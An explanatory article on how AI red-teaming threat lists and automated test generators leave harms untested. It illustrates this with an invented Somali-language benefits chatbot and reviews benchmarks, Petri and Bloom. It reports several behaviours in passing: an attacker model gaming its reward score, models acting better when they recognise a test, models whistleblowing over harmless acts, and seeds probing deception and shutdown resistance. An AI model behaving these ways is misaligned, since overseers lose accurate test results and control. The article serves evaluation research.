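# Who decides which failures a model-generated threat list leaves out

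## What is a threat list, and how can it leave a harm untested?

A threat list is a list of possible failures or harms that people use to choose what to test or assess in an AI system. It can come from a workshop, a regulator's guidance or a company's catalogue of forbidden content. Increasingly, developers get one by describing the system to a language model and asking what could go wrong. Nobody has the time or money to test for everything, so testers work from the list, and a harm missing from it usually goes untested.

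A language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to do tasks such as writing, translating and summarising. It is the part of a chatbot that writes the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk management into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, mitigating them, and governing the whole process. Threat lists are part of identifying risks, and the later work depends on them.

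Several kinds of assessment start from a threat list. In red teaming, people or another model deliberately try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, trace the practice from military war games, in which a team played the enemy to expose flaws in a plan, through computer security. They argue that AI testers inherited the idea that harm comes from a hostile person, which draws attention away from harms that ordinary users meet without an attacker. A benchmark gives every system the same fixed set of tasks or questions so that people can compare the scores. An impact assessment examines what a technology or project may do to people, and often ranks those effects by importance.

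Many of these exercises borrow their list from a harm taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for sorting risks or test cases. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* catalogues 26 taxonomies, which differ a great deal. It lists three risk areas for Meta's safety checks of its Llama 2 model and twenty tags for Anthropic's early red-teaming data. Anthropic's list is longer but has no entry for unqualified medical, financial and legal advice, which Meta's includes.

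### One chatbot, from description to release

In an invented example, a city's benefits office builds a chatbot to answer questions about housing and disability payments in English and Somali. The project manager gives a language model a two-page description of the system and asks how the chatbot could cause harm. The model returns forty entries. Her team merges the ones that overlap, scores the rest for likelihood and severity, and keeps the top ten. A tester writes twenty questions for each, puts them to the chatbot and saves the 200 answers. A second language model, the scorer, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The manager reads a one-page summary, fixes the two faults listed in it and releases the chatbot.

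The chatbot could also give some claimants an outdated appeal deadline. Last year a change in the law cut the time for appealing a refused claim from two months to one. The office corrected its English leaflet but forgot the Somali one, and the chatbot draws on both. A claimant who asks in Somali gets the old deadline, appeals in the sixth week and loses a payment she was owed.

The process had five chances to lose this harm.

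### Where the harm drops out

A harm can be left out before anyone writes the list. Suppose the manager's description of the chatbot mentions "residents who want to claim benefits" but not the Somali version, which a contractor added late. The language model then lists harms for an English chatbot, and even a good list of those may miss harms specific to the Somali version.

People who build tests often leave such gaps. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 makers and users of red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke bad answers. They found that the interviewees' idea of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 19 worked only on exchanges of one question and one answer. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the finding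 is better supported for research datasets than for companies' private work.

The tester's instructions can narrow the search in the same way. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were simply to find bad behaviour of any kind, while others named a single risk area and its subcategories. They conclude that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, and that coverage is therefore a design decision.

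Suppose instead that the description is good, with a full paragraph on Somali speakers. The model lists forty threats, including insults, leaked personal data and invented benefits, but none concerns an outdated deadline in one of the two languages. This is an omission in the narrow sense, meaning a harm that could occur but has no entry on the threat list in use. A bad description also leaves the list without an entry, but then the list-writer has answered the question it was given, and the description has to be fixed first.

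Few tools help with this step. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) gathered 390 tools for auditing AI systems, up to September 2023, and classed only 45 as aids to discovering harms. Far more were for evaluating systems or managing standards, which requires already knowing what to look for. Language models have since begun to help, and some tools now use them to write the goals, the entries that specify which bad behaviour a tester should look for.

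Merging is harder to spot because the harm still seems to be on the list. Say the model did return "gives an outdated appeal deadline in Somali". The team merges it and six other entries into "gives inaccurate information", and the tester writes twenty questions for that entry, all in English and all about payment rates. The summary shows a pass for "gives inaccurate information".

AILuminate, a widely used benchmark from the non-profit industry association MLCommons, has an entry this broad. It tests chatbots in twelve hazard categories, one of which, "specialized advice", covers elections, finance, health and law. Under the scoring rule for version 1.0, annotators check whether an answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). The Somali answer, with the wrong deadline and a closing line about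 consulting a professional, would pass. The office could not run the test on it anyway, because MLCommons offers the AILuminate safety test only in English, French and Chinese.

An ambiguous word on the list can also leave a harm untested. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) point out in *The AI Risk Repository* that "privacy" means a model leaking its training data in one framework and freedom from government surveillance in another. A team that lists "privacy" but tests only for leaks has not tested for surveillance.

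The benefits team then ranks the harms. Risk is usually defined as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so the team scores each from one to five and multiplies the two scores. The deadline error gets two for likelihood because few users write in Somali, and three for severity because it is not fatal. Its total of six puts it well outside the ten highest-ranked harms. The team has not been careless, but the likelihood score is an average over all users. For a Somali speaker who asks about appeals, the wrong answer is close to certain.

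MLCommons has published choices of this kind. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) has a taxonomy of thirteen hazard categories but tests for only seven. Specialised advice was among the six without tests. The taxonomy included categories that involve activity widely recognised as illegal across countries or that pose heightened risks to society. An outdated appeal deadline fits neither criterion well. Version 1.0 added tests for specialised advice, under the disclaimer rule. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers attempts to get round a model's safeguards, applies eleven of the twelve categories and leaves out specialised advice, the one a benefits office would most want. A buyer who sees only the final grade may never read about these exclusions.

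Scoring is the last stage at which the harm can be missed, even after a test has exposed it. The tester asks in Somali about appeals, and the chatbot wrongly answers "two months". The scorer has categories for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm but none for false information, so it marks the answer harmless.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured a loss of this kind. They ran eight automatic scorers over the same model outputs, and one researcher labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand, counting 48 as harmful. OpenAI's Moderation tool, which has no misinformation category, missed 35 of the 48, and 23 of those misses were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news. Because the labels come from one person and the prompts from one English dataset, the proportions may not carry over to other tests, but scorers should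 still tend to miss harms they have no category for.

Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Fifty-three reused an existing taxonomy, four proposed their own and 19 used none. A category missing from a popular taxonomy will therefore be missing from many studies whose researchers did not decide to leave it out.

However the harm was left out, the manager's summary does not mention appeal deadlines in Somali, so she cannot tell whether the chatbot passed a test on them or was never tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not mean the risks are low. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* similarly cautions buyers that the benchmark covers only the hazards and types of user in its standard, and that a good grade means relatively safe, not free of risk.

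The faults that leave a harm untested need different fixes. Asking the model for forty more harms may add one that the list omitted, but it won't fix a bad description, an over-broad entry, an overly strict cut-off or a scorer with a missing category. Only the scorer's fault leaves evidence, because someone can go back and read the saved answers.

### Measuring what a list contains

Researchers who want to know how much a list leaves out need something to compare it with. They take a reference set, a collection of harms from some other source, and count how many of them the list contains:

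coverage = reference harms that appear on the list ÷ all harms in the reference set

Suppose the city's welfare advisers write down ten harms they expect from a benefits chatbot, and a model's list of eight entries contains four of them. Coverage is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The model's other four entries do not affect coverage, whether they are nonsense or real harms that the advisers forgot.

Coverage depends on the reference set and on what counts as a match. If a Somali community group adds five harms that the model's list lacks, coverage falls from 40% to about 27% (4 ÷ 15), even though the list is unchanged. A lenient judge might accept "gives inaccurate information" as a match for the outdated deadline, which would raise the original score to 50%. Merging specific harms into broad entries can therefore make a list look more complete than the resulting tests are.

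A complete reference set would show which harms a threat list leaves out, but none exists. Bengio and colleagues note that when a system can face a very large range of situations, its developers typically cannot anticipate every way people might use it. Some harms become known only through records of real incidents. Every reference set is also a list that somebody made, so it can omit harms in most of the same ways.

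### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The nearest thing to a common reference set is the MIT AI Risk Repository, and several studies of threat lists use its categories. Slattery and colleagues built it by searching for published frameworks of AI risk, asking experts for more, and extracting each risk into one database. The March 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A taxonomy of seven domains sorts them by the kind of harm:

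- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The database divides risks into 24 subdomains. Its frameworks cover eight of them on average, with individual frameworks covering from one to 20. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7% of the frameworks, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3%. So by this measure, published lists are also very incomplete, even though specialists wrote most of them.

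The Repository is also a limited standard for measuring coverage. Slattery and colleagues left out documents in languages other than English and frameworks that cover a single sector or a single place. Each of these rules would exclude a Somali-language guide to what goes wrong in benefits offices. They also did not record how likely or how severe each risk is. The collection keeps growing, so a coverage figure needs to include the date of the edition used. Three months earlier, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reported just over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks.

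Subdomains also cover a wide range of harms. By the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the outdated deadline belongs under "false or misleading information" and arguably also under "unequal performance across groups". If a threat list's only entry on false information were about invented quotations from politicians, the list would get full credit for the first subdomain but give testers no reason to ask about appeals.

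### Plausibility, severity and novelty

Coverage is easy to confuse with three other qualities that researchers rate. Plausibility is whether a listed harm could happen. Severity is how bad it would be if it did. Novelty is how non-obvious the harm is, usually according to judges who read the entry.

The outdated deadline is highly plausible and, for the claimant, severe. It has almost no novelty, since any welfare adviser would think of it within minutes. An entry in which the chatbot slowly talks claimants out of trusting their own doctors would score much higher for novelty, and perhaps for severity. A list full of such entries could impress every judge and still omit the deadline. Researchers who find that the harms a model lists are more novel than those people list have learned about the entries on the list, but someone still has to compare it with another source to learn what is missing.

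## How does a language model write the goals for a safety test?

The benefits office asked a language model one question and used the answer as its list. Researchers who test AI systems at scale need entries that another program can act on. In automated red teaming, one model reads a goal and writes messages intended to elicit the behaviour described in the goal. Another model, or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), then grades the tested system's replies. A goal such as "gives an outdated appeal deadline" is useful only if it comes with a way to tell whether the system did so.

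Some people who make these lists tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person, but the main automated methods start from a few examples, a taxonomy or a description of one behaviour. People have usually made the largest choices before the model starts, although the list can look like the model's own work because the model writes most of the text.

### Generating goals from examples

Early automated red teamers tended to find one message that worked and repeat it with small changes. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (December 2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to fix this by first collecting many different goals and then training an attacking model to pursue them. They reasoned that a system that refuses to explain how to hijack a car may still explain how to launder money, so each should be a separate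 goal.

The researchers' simplest way of getting goals was a single request. They wrote two examples, telling the user they have won a car and persuading the user to exercise daily, and asked a model for 200 more that were "all quite diverse". Each goal had an instruction and a criterion, such as "urges daily exercise". They later asked a second model, as a yes-or-no question, whether the tested system's reply met the criterion.

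The goals were deliberately harmless, and the request described them as "fairly random and irrelevant". The researchers were testing whether a system would obey instructions hidden in a web page or in another program's output, and obeying any such instruction, even a harmless one, is a failure. The researchers also chose the types of goal, which included phrases to repeat, questions to answer, links to insert and styles to write in. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote the specific goals within those types.

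So a model can produce a long list of goals from two examples, although models asked for ideas tend to return common ones. The experiment is little help in studying omissions, because a list of random goals isn't meant to cover any particular set.

For unsafe content, the researchers needed real harms, so they used a public Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers instead of asking a model to think of harms. A model then rewrote each entry as a goal and a criterion. One example that showed the model how to do this turned the question "How do you embezzle money?" into the goal "explain how to embezzle money". The researchers asked for criteria this specific and warned against broad ones such as "explains how to commit a crime". This protects well against the over-broad entries that merging creates.

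With this method, the people who wrote the original prompts chose the harms. If none of them asked about welfare appeals, the conversion could not add the subject. The researchers also discarded conversations with more than one user message, which left 5,000 examples for training and 654 for testing. A harm that takes several exchanges to appear was therefore less likely to become a goal.

### What the reward favours

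A goal can be on the list and still get little attention in training. Beutel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score, or reward. For unsafe content, they measured an attack's success with an equal average of two numbers:

success score = 0.5 × goal check + 0.5 × moderation score

For the goal check, the second model estimates the probability that the reply meets the criterion. The moderation score comes from OpenAI's Moderation tool, which rates text against a fixed set of categories, none of which covers misinformation.

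Suppose the goal is to get the tested chatbot to state a wrong appeal deadline, and it does. The goal check is close to 1 and the moderation score close to 0, so the success score is about 0.5. A reply full of insults that never mentions deadlines would also get about 0.5. If the goal had been to provoke insults, the insulting reply would get close to 1. This suggests that a harm outside the moderation categories can get at most half of the available success score, and that training will tend to neglect it. Beutel and colleagues did not test this directly.

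Beutel and colleagues report that their attacking model often ended up pursuing the moderation score and largely ignoring the specific goal. Their results are consistent with this. The three versions of the model succeeded between 79% and 89% of the time by the moderation score, but by the goal check the simplest version succeeded 15% of the time and the other two 3%. The main success rate for unsafe content also used only the moderation score, so a reply that fulfilled its goal but fell outside the moderation categories counted as a failed attack. The problem did not arise in the tests with hidden instructions, where the goal check was the only measure of success.

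Anyone who reads that such a system trained on 5,000 varied goals should therefore ask what the reward paid for.

### Filling in a taxonomy

Other teams begin with categories and have a model fill them in. The clearest account of how this works is Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, which describes a system called HARM. The researchers chose eight top categories from earlier literature and their own experience with language models:

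- bias and fairness
- crime and illegality
- harm and safety
- unethical and immoral behaviour
- environmental and social ethics
- privacy
- misinformation and truthfulness
- high-stakes professional guidance

They wanted three further levels of detail under each. For bias, they reused an existing set of demographic terms. They then asked GPT-4, another OpenAI model, to build similar structures for the other seven, and refined its drafts over several rounds. The finished taxonomy has 71 broad dimensions, 274 groups within them and 2,255 specific terms. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, turned these into about 128,000 test questions, sampled to spread evenly across the terms.

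Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 excels at listing similar concepts within a topic, so they used it for that, and people supplied the topics. The eight categories were also meant to capture improper intentions users might have, and a claimant who asks when to appeal has none. A wrong deadline could still be listed under high-stakes professional guidance, which includes legal questions, but only if GPT-4 or a researcher thought of welfare appeals while filling in that category.

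*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives its system only the names of 314 risks from AIR, a taxonomy based on regulation and policy. Given a name such as "hate speech", one component identifies narrower parts, such as coded language, and settings where they might occur, such as news commentary or academic writing. Another component writes test cases, each with a description of the harm and of the reply that would count as a failure. A model therefore decided which situations to test, starting from risks based on laws and policies that the taxonomy's makers had chosen.

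Another component keeps the tests within those 314 risks. It compares each test case with the original scope and triggers a replacement if the case has moved too far from it. This stops the tests from becoming irrelevant, but it would also discard a test case that covered a real harm with no category.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes its categories from Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that sorts unsafe text into 14 types. It crosses these with eleven styles of request to make a grid of 154 cells, then trains several attacking models to fill as many cells as possible. Llama Guard 3 also scores how unsafe each reply is and assigns it a category, so Meta's list determines both what the system looks for and what it can recognise.

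In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA tried to avoid relying on the categories of safety classifiers. They warn that an attacking model trained against a classifier may learn to provoke only profanity, even if the classifier can detect other harms. They argue that developers should write out their goals and report success for each one. Their own model accepts any goal in ordinary language. A larger model expands the goal into specific examples and writes a marking guide, which a judge model uses to score the replies during training.

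To test whether this would work for new goals, the researchers trained the model on 15 goals and held back six. Both sets came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Most of the training goals were types of offensive language, such as insults, threats and slurs. The held-back goals mostly concerned code, and three of the six were references to nonexistent software packages, each in a different programming language. The version that did best in validation raised the average success rate on the held-back goals from 20.9% to 29.4%, and another version reached 37.8%.

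The improvement suggests that a model can learn to pursue a goal it has not encountered before. The experiment could not test whether a model can think of a goal that its developers have not thought of, because Garak already had an entry for each of the six goals and a detector for the corresponding failure.

Some held-back goals had a success rate of zero because the larger model, while expanding them, had changed their details so much that the attacks no longer targeted what the detector was checking. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that people need to vet goal descriptions carefully. The benefits office lost its deadline entry in a similar way, when the team merged it into a broader one.

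In all four systems, people had settled the top level of the list before a model wrote anything.

| System | Who chose the main categories or goals | What a model added | What marked the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | The researchers | Most subcategories and the test questions | A language model, or a model trained to score safety |
| AutoRedTeamer | The makers of the AIR taxonomy | Situations and test cases | A language model |
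| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | Meta, for its classifier | Test messages | Meta's classifier |
| NVIDIA's model | The researchers, from garak | Examples and marking guides | A language model in training, garak's detectors for held-back goals |

### Diversity within the given categories

Developers of these systems often report that their tests are diverse or have high coverage. Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of the grid's cells that are filled, so a system that fills all 154 cells scores 100%, no matter how many harms the grid leaves out. Measuring the coverage of a threat list instead means comparing the list with harms from some other source.

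The grid leaves out some failures. Llama Guard 3 has a category for false information about elections, including the time and place of voting, but none for false information about benefits. The nearest category, specialised advice, covers replies that contain financial, medical or legal advice, whether or not the advice is correct. A wrong date for a benefits appeal therefore has no clear place in the grid.

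If a welfare adviser persuaded the researchers to add a fifteenth category, the grid would grow by eleven cells to 165, and the same tests' coverage would fall from 100% to about 93%. The earlier score would not have shown that the category was missing.

Another common measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Researchers convert each test into an embedding and calculate how far apart the embeddings are. Zhou and colleagues used this measure to compare AutoRedTeamer's tests with those of AIR-Bench, a human-curated benchmark, in three groups of categories. They found that the two sets of tests were spread about equally widely.

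But both sets of tests came from the same 314 risks. The comparison is good evidence that a model can match people at writing varied tests from a shared list. A harm outside the list would be missing from both sets, and measuring the distances between existing tests would not reveal it. Beutel and colleagues, who also used embeddings, acknowledge that it is unclear how to measure the diversity of goals.

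### Seed instructions for an automated auditor

Petri, which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025, does not need a taxonomy. Its users write seed instructions, short texts that tell an automated auditor what situation or behaviour to investigate. One built-in seed is about a model that flatters a user during a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, the auditor uses the seed to invent the user, write the tested model's background instructions and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the conversation on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted flattery.

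People write the built-in seeds. Anthropic ran the first 111 on 14 models. These seeds covered deception, flattery, encouragement of delusions, cooperation with harmful requests, resistance to shutdown and attempts to gain power, among other behaviours. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more in January, for a total of 181, and the current documentation gives the number as over 170.

Anthropic says its researchers brainstorm widely for seeds, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then drop ideas that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to produce an informative result. Finally, they try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily.

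Someone in this circle must therefore think of a harm, and it must then survive the filter. The January additions suggest what interests the circle. They include AI agents that collude with one another, conflicts between professional duties and ethics, and private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. These are serious subjects, but a researcher thinking about them might well filter out a seed about an old leaflet.

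Anthropic invites outsiders to submit seeds through GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This allows more people to contribute, though mainly those who already use GitHub.

The mixture of seeds also affects the scores. Anthropic advises readers to compare models with one another and not to read much into the absolute numbers, because those depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour. It calls the number of such seeds "largely arbitrary". The same model would probably get a higher average deception score if a fifth of the seeds tempted it to deceive than if a twentieth did.

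Because the auditor improvises, it may find behaviour nobody asked it to look for. While running the first seeds, Anthropic saw models try to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they had been placed in. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic had already described this kind of whistleblowing in its assessment of the Claude 4 models, so this is only weak evidence that Petri finds harms its developers had not thought of.

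### When a model writes the scenarios

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, has a model do more of the writing. A researcher describes one behaviour and can add example conversations. A model first works out what the description means and how the behaviour might appear (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). It then invents scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the tested model. An automated agent plays these out, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the behaviour appeared.

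The developers intended Petri for finding out which behaviours occur and Bloom for measuring how often a given behaviour occurs.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the handover coincided with the release of Petri 3.0. Anthropic also announced that it had integrated Bloom with Petri. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a user describes a behaviour, and a model writes the seed instructions and a detailed marking guide. The user can edit the scenarios before the audit runs. The software comes with over 20 ready-made behaviours, including flattery, political bias and data theft.

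A model can now write seeds, but only about a behaviour that a person has named. If the benefits office picked "political bias" from the menu, Petri Bloom could produce a hundred scenarios without mentioning an appeal deadline.

Even after a developer names the behaviour to test, the choice of model affects which scenarios the test includes, including when the developer picks the model for convenience. Gupta and colleagues asked several models for political questions that would test for bias, using Claude Opus 4.1 as the baseline. Questions from GPT-5 were largely neutral, as were those written with web search switched on. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any of the other models.

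Examples also affect what kind of test a model writes. In a test of whether models favour their own work, Gupta and colleagues found that one example conversation raised the measured rate of bias, while more examples of the same kind added little. Without an example, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to write a different but equally valid kind of test. The example made the test better at detecting one form of the bias, but probably less likely to cover others.

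The number of tests can also overstate their variety. Bloom has a diversity setting between 0 and 1. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten separate scenarios plus four variations of each. Readers who know only that a behaviour was tested 50 times cannot tell whether the model wrote 50 separate scenarios or only ten.

Some proposals would automate seed writing entirely. A model would write a batch of seeds, run them through Petri, keep the ones that provoked the worst behaviour and write variations on those. If the search scores seeds on Petri's judging dimensions, a seed that exposes a harm outside them will look like a failure, and the search will drop it. The moderation score created much the same problem for OpenAI's attacking model. A bonus for seeds that differ from earlier ones would widen the search, but it would not help with this harm if the dimensions also define what counts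 as different.

### The case for automation

Developers have good reasons to automate this work. Anthropic argues that possible behaviours are far too numerous and complex for researchers to test by hand. It estimates that Petri lets a researcher test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on effort. Gupta and colleagues needed a few days to produce tests for four behaviours and compare 16 models on them. According to Mitchell, Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

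Automation also makes it easier to test every model the same way, on a scale that a human team could hardly manage for every new release. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran all 181 seeds on each model with two different auditors, which produced 362 conversations per model. Three judge models scored each conversation, giving 1,086 scores per model.

Automated testing can reduce omissions, but only among harms already on the list. If software can test all forty of the benefits office's entries, a harm no longer has to be dropped at the ranking stage because its likelihood score is low.

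The evidence for these tools is fairly strong when somebody has already described the behaviour to test for. Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten peculiar habits, and Bloom could tell the altered models from ordinary ones for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading the conversations that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. The best judge model's scores also agreed well with human scores on 40 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

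Bloom's results are less repeatable than those of a fixed list of questions because it generates new scenarios each time it runs, even with the same settings. The overall rates usually vary little, but in the test of self-favouring bias, changing how much the evaluating model reasoned could change the models' ranking. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration, while three other Claude models changed places. Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish their settings with every result.

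Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they otherwise would. To make Petri more realistic, Anthropic rewrote many of its seeds and added a filter for implausible messages from the auditor. On Claude models, the two changes together cut signs of test awareness by a median of 47%. They also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that the tested models missed them, which means a seed can keep its subject but no longer test for it.

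Gupta and colleagues consider Bloom less suitable for evaluations that depend on whether an answer is objectively correct, because the judge model may not be able to verify it. For example, unless the judge was given the new law, it would probably miss the outdated appeal deadline in a clear and polite answer.

Anthropic wrote that the 111 scenarios in its first release were too few to explore many unusual cases, and that using current AI systems as auditors limits what the tests can find. Zhou and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the abilities and biases of AutoRedTeamer's component models limit how varied its tests can be.

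AI systems have become good at fixing failures that someone has already identified. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had devised better remedies for failures such as deception than 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Anthropic concluded that it may soon be practical to automate research on "well-characterized failures". The result leaves open how well the same systems would find failures that nobody has yet described.

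## Which kinds of harm do language models name too rarely?

If models tend to leave out the same kinds of harm, the benefits office could add them by hand. The most direct attempt to find such a pattern is dated, because it tested models from 2023 and earlier. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) compared the harms that four models named with the harms that journalists reported. GPT-4 almost never mentioned failures of AI governance, and it never mentioned accidents involving autonomous machines such as driverless cars, or the difficulty of recognising AI-generated content.

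### Four models against the news

Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 91,930 English-language news articles about AI, published by 266 outlets in 30 countries between January 2020 and June 2023. Of these, 17,590 mentioned negative impacts. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to extract the harms from each of these articles and to write a separate, neutral description of the technology. This produced 37,689 pairs, each matching a description with a harm, and the researchers kept 514 of them for testing.

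The researchers gave the 514 descriptions to GPT-4 and to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked for one negative impact in a sentence. They first gave two other models, GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, extra training (fine-tuning) on 32,035 of the news pairs. A program that groups texts by topic sorted the news harms into ten categories, and they then sorted the models' answers into the same ten by hand.

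| Category | News sample | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
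| Miscellaneous | 6.4% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Physical and digital harms | 5.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Security | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Nearly half of GPT-4's answers concerned privacy or the economy, compared with about a quarter of the news sample. Four of its answers (0.77%) concerned governance, compared with 37 items (7.19%) in the news sample. It missed two small categories entirely, AI-generated content (ten news items) and autonomous systems (six).

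One description was of driverless cars being tested in American cities. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct both answered that professional drivers could lose their jobs. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B answered that the cars might be less cautious than human drivers and cause more accidents.

Nobody could have spotted the gap by reading GPT-4's answers one at a time, because all 514 described real negative impacts and the researchers rated 99% of them very plausible. The fine-tuned models covered all ten categories, but 15% of GPT-3's outputs and 9% of Mistral-7B's were not negative impacts.

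### How far to trust the comparison

The fine-tuned models had an advantage because they were trained on the same news collection that served as the benchmark. Their closer match to it shows that training on a source shifts a model towards that source's emphasis, but it isn't evidence that these models would find harms journalists overlook.

Journalists overlook some harms. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that alienation and loss of agency appear in research on AI harms but did not emerge as categories in their news sample. The emphasis may also depend on the news source. A later study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), analyses how coverage of AI risks varies between countries and political outlooks, using 33 categories instead of ten.

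Part of the gap could also come from the sorting, since a program sorted the news and people sorted the answers. But people put 6% to 9% of the fine-tuned models' answers under governance, so the sorting method probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's 0.77%.

The governance gap matters less for testing than its size suggests, because much of that category concerns missing laws or accountability, which a tester cannot provoke in a chatbot. Given the same general description of AI, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B named the need for a global regulatory framework, while GPT-4 named the spread of fake news, which is more useful to a red team. The omission is more serious in an impact assessment, where somebody has to ask who will compensate a claimant after the chatbot gives her the wrong deadline.

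That deadline belongs in the accuracy and reliability category, which came up slightly more often in GPT-4's answers than in the news, so comparing categories would not show that the deadline was missing.

### From one answer to fifty

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked for one harm per description, so they measured which harm a model names first. Most people who want a threat list ask for more than one harm, and a model that names job losses first might well name crashes second.

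Some arithmetic shows how much a longer list could help. If a model names a category with probability *p* in each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance that the category appears at least once in *n* answers is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At GPT-4's rate for governance, 0.77%, fifty answers would have about a 32% chance of including at least one governance entry. At the news sample's rate, 7.19%, the chance would be about 98%. A 95% chance would require about 390 answers at the lower rate and about 40 at the higher.

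A model might occasionally name a category that appeared in none of the 514 answers. That count is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would give a 25% chance of at least one mention in fifty answers. These rates are averages over hundreds of technologies, so the chance for any one system could be much higher or lower.

Answers from one model are rarely independent, and repetition lowers the chance that any of them mentions governance. Suppose the fifty answers are ten ideas, each phrased in five ways. The model then has ten chances to name governance instead of fifty. At the lower rate, the probability of at least one mention falls from 32% to about 7%, and at the higher rate from 98% to about 53%.

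How much a model repeats itself depends on how people ask. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to invent products for college students. They scored the diversity of each set of 100 ideas as one minus the average similarity between the ideas' embeddings, so a higher score means more varied ideas. Ideas written in long lists scored 0.679, compared with 0.452 for ideas from 100 separate conversations, one from each. A model writing a list can avoid what it has already written, but in a new conversation it tends to start with the same idea. The benefits office was therefore right to ask for forty harms at once, and a single list may do better than the formula predicts.

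### How alike are models' ideas?

Research on brainstorming measures this sameness better than research on harms does. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people each submitted one idea, with or without ChatGPT's help. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute, where two of the three work, reports in its summary, *New in Nature*, that 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas shared overlapping concepts. According to Penn Today, the ideas of people without ChatGPT were all unique. If twenty testers each asked the same chatbot for one harm, their combined list could contain far fewer than twenty different harms.

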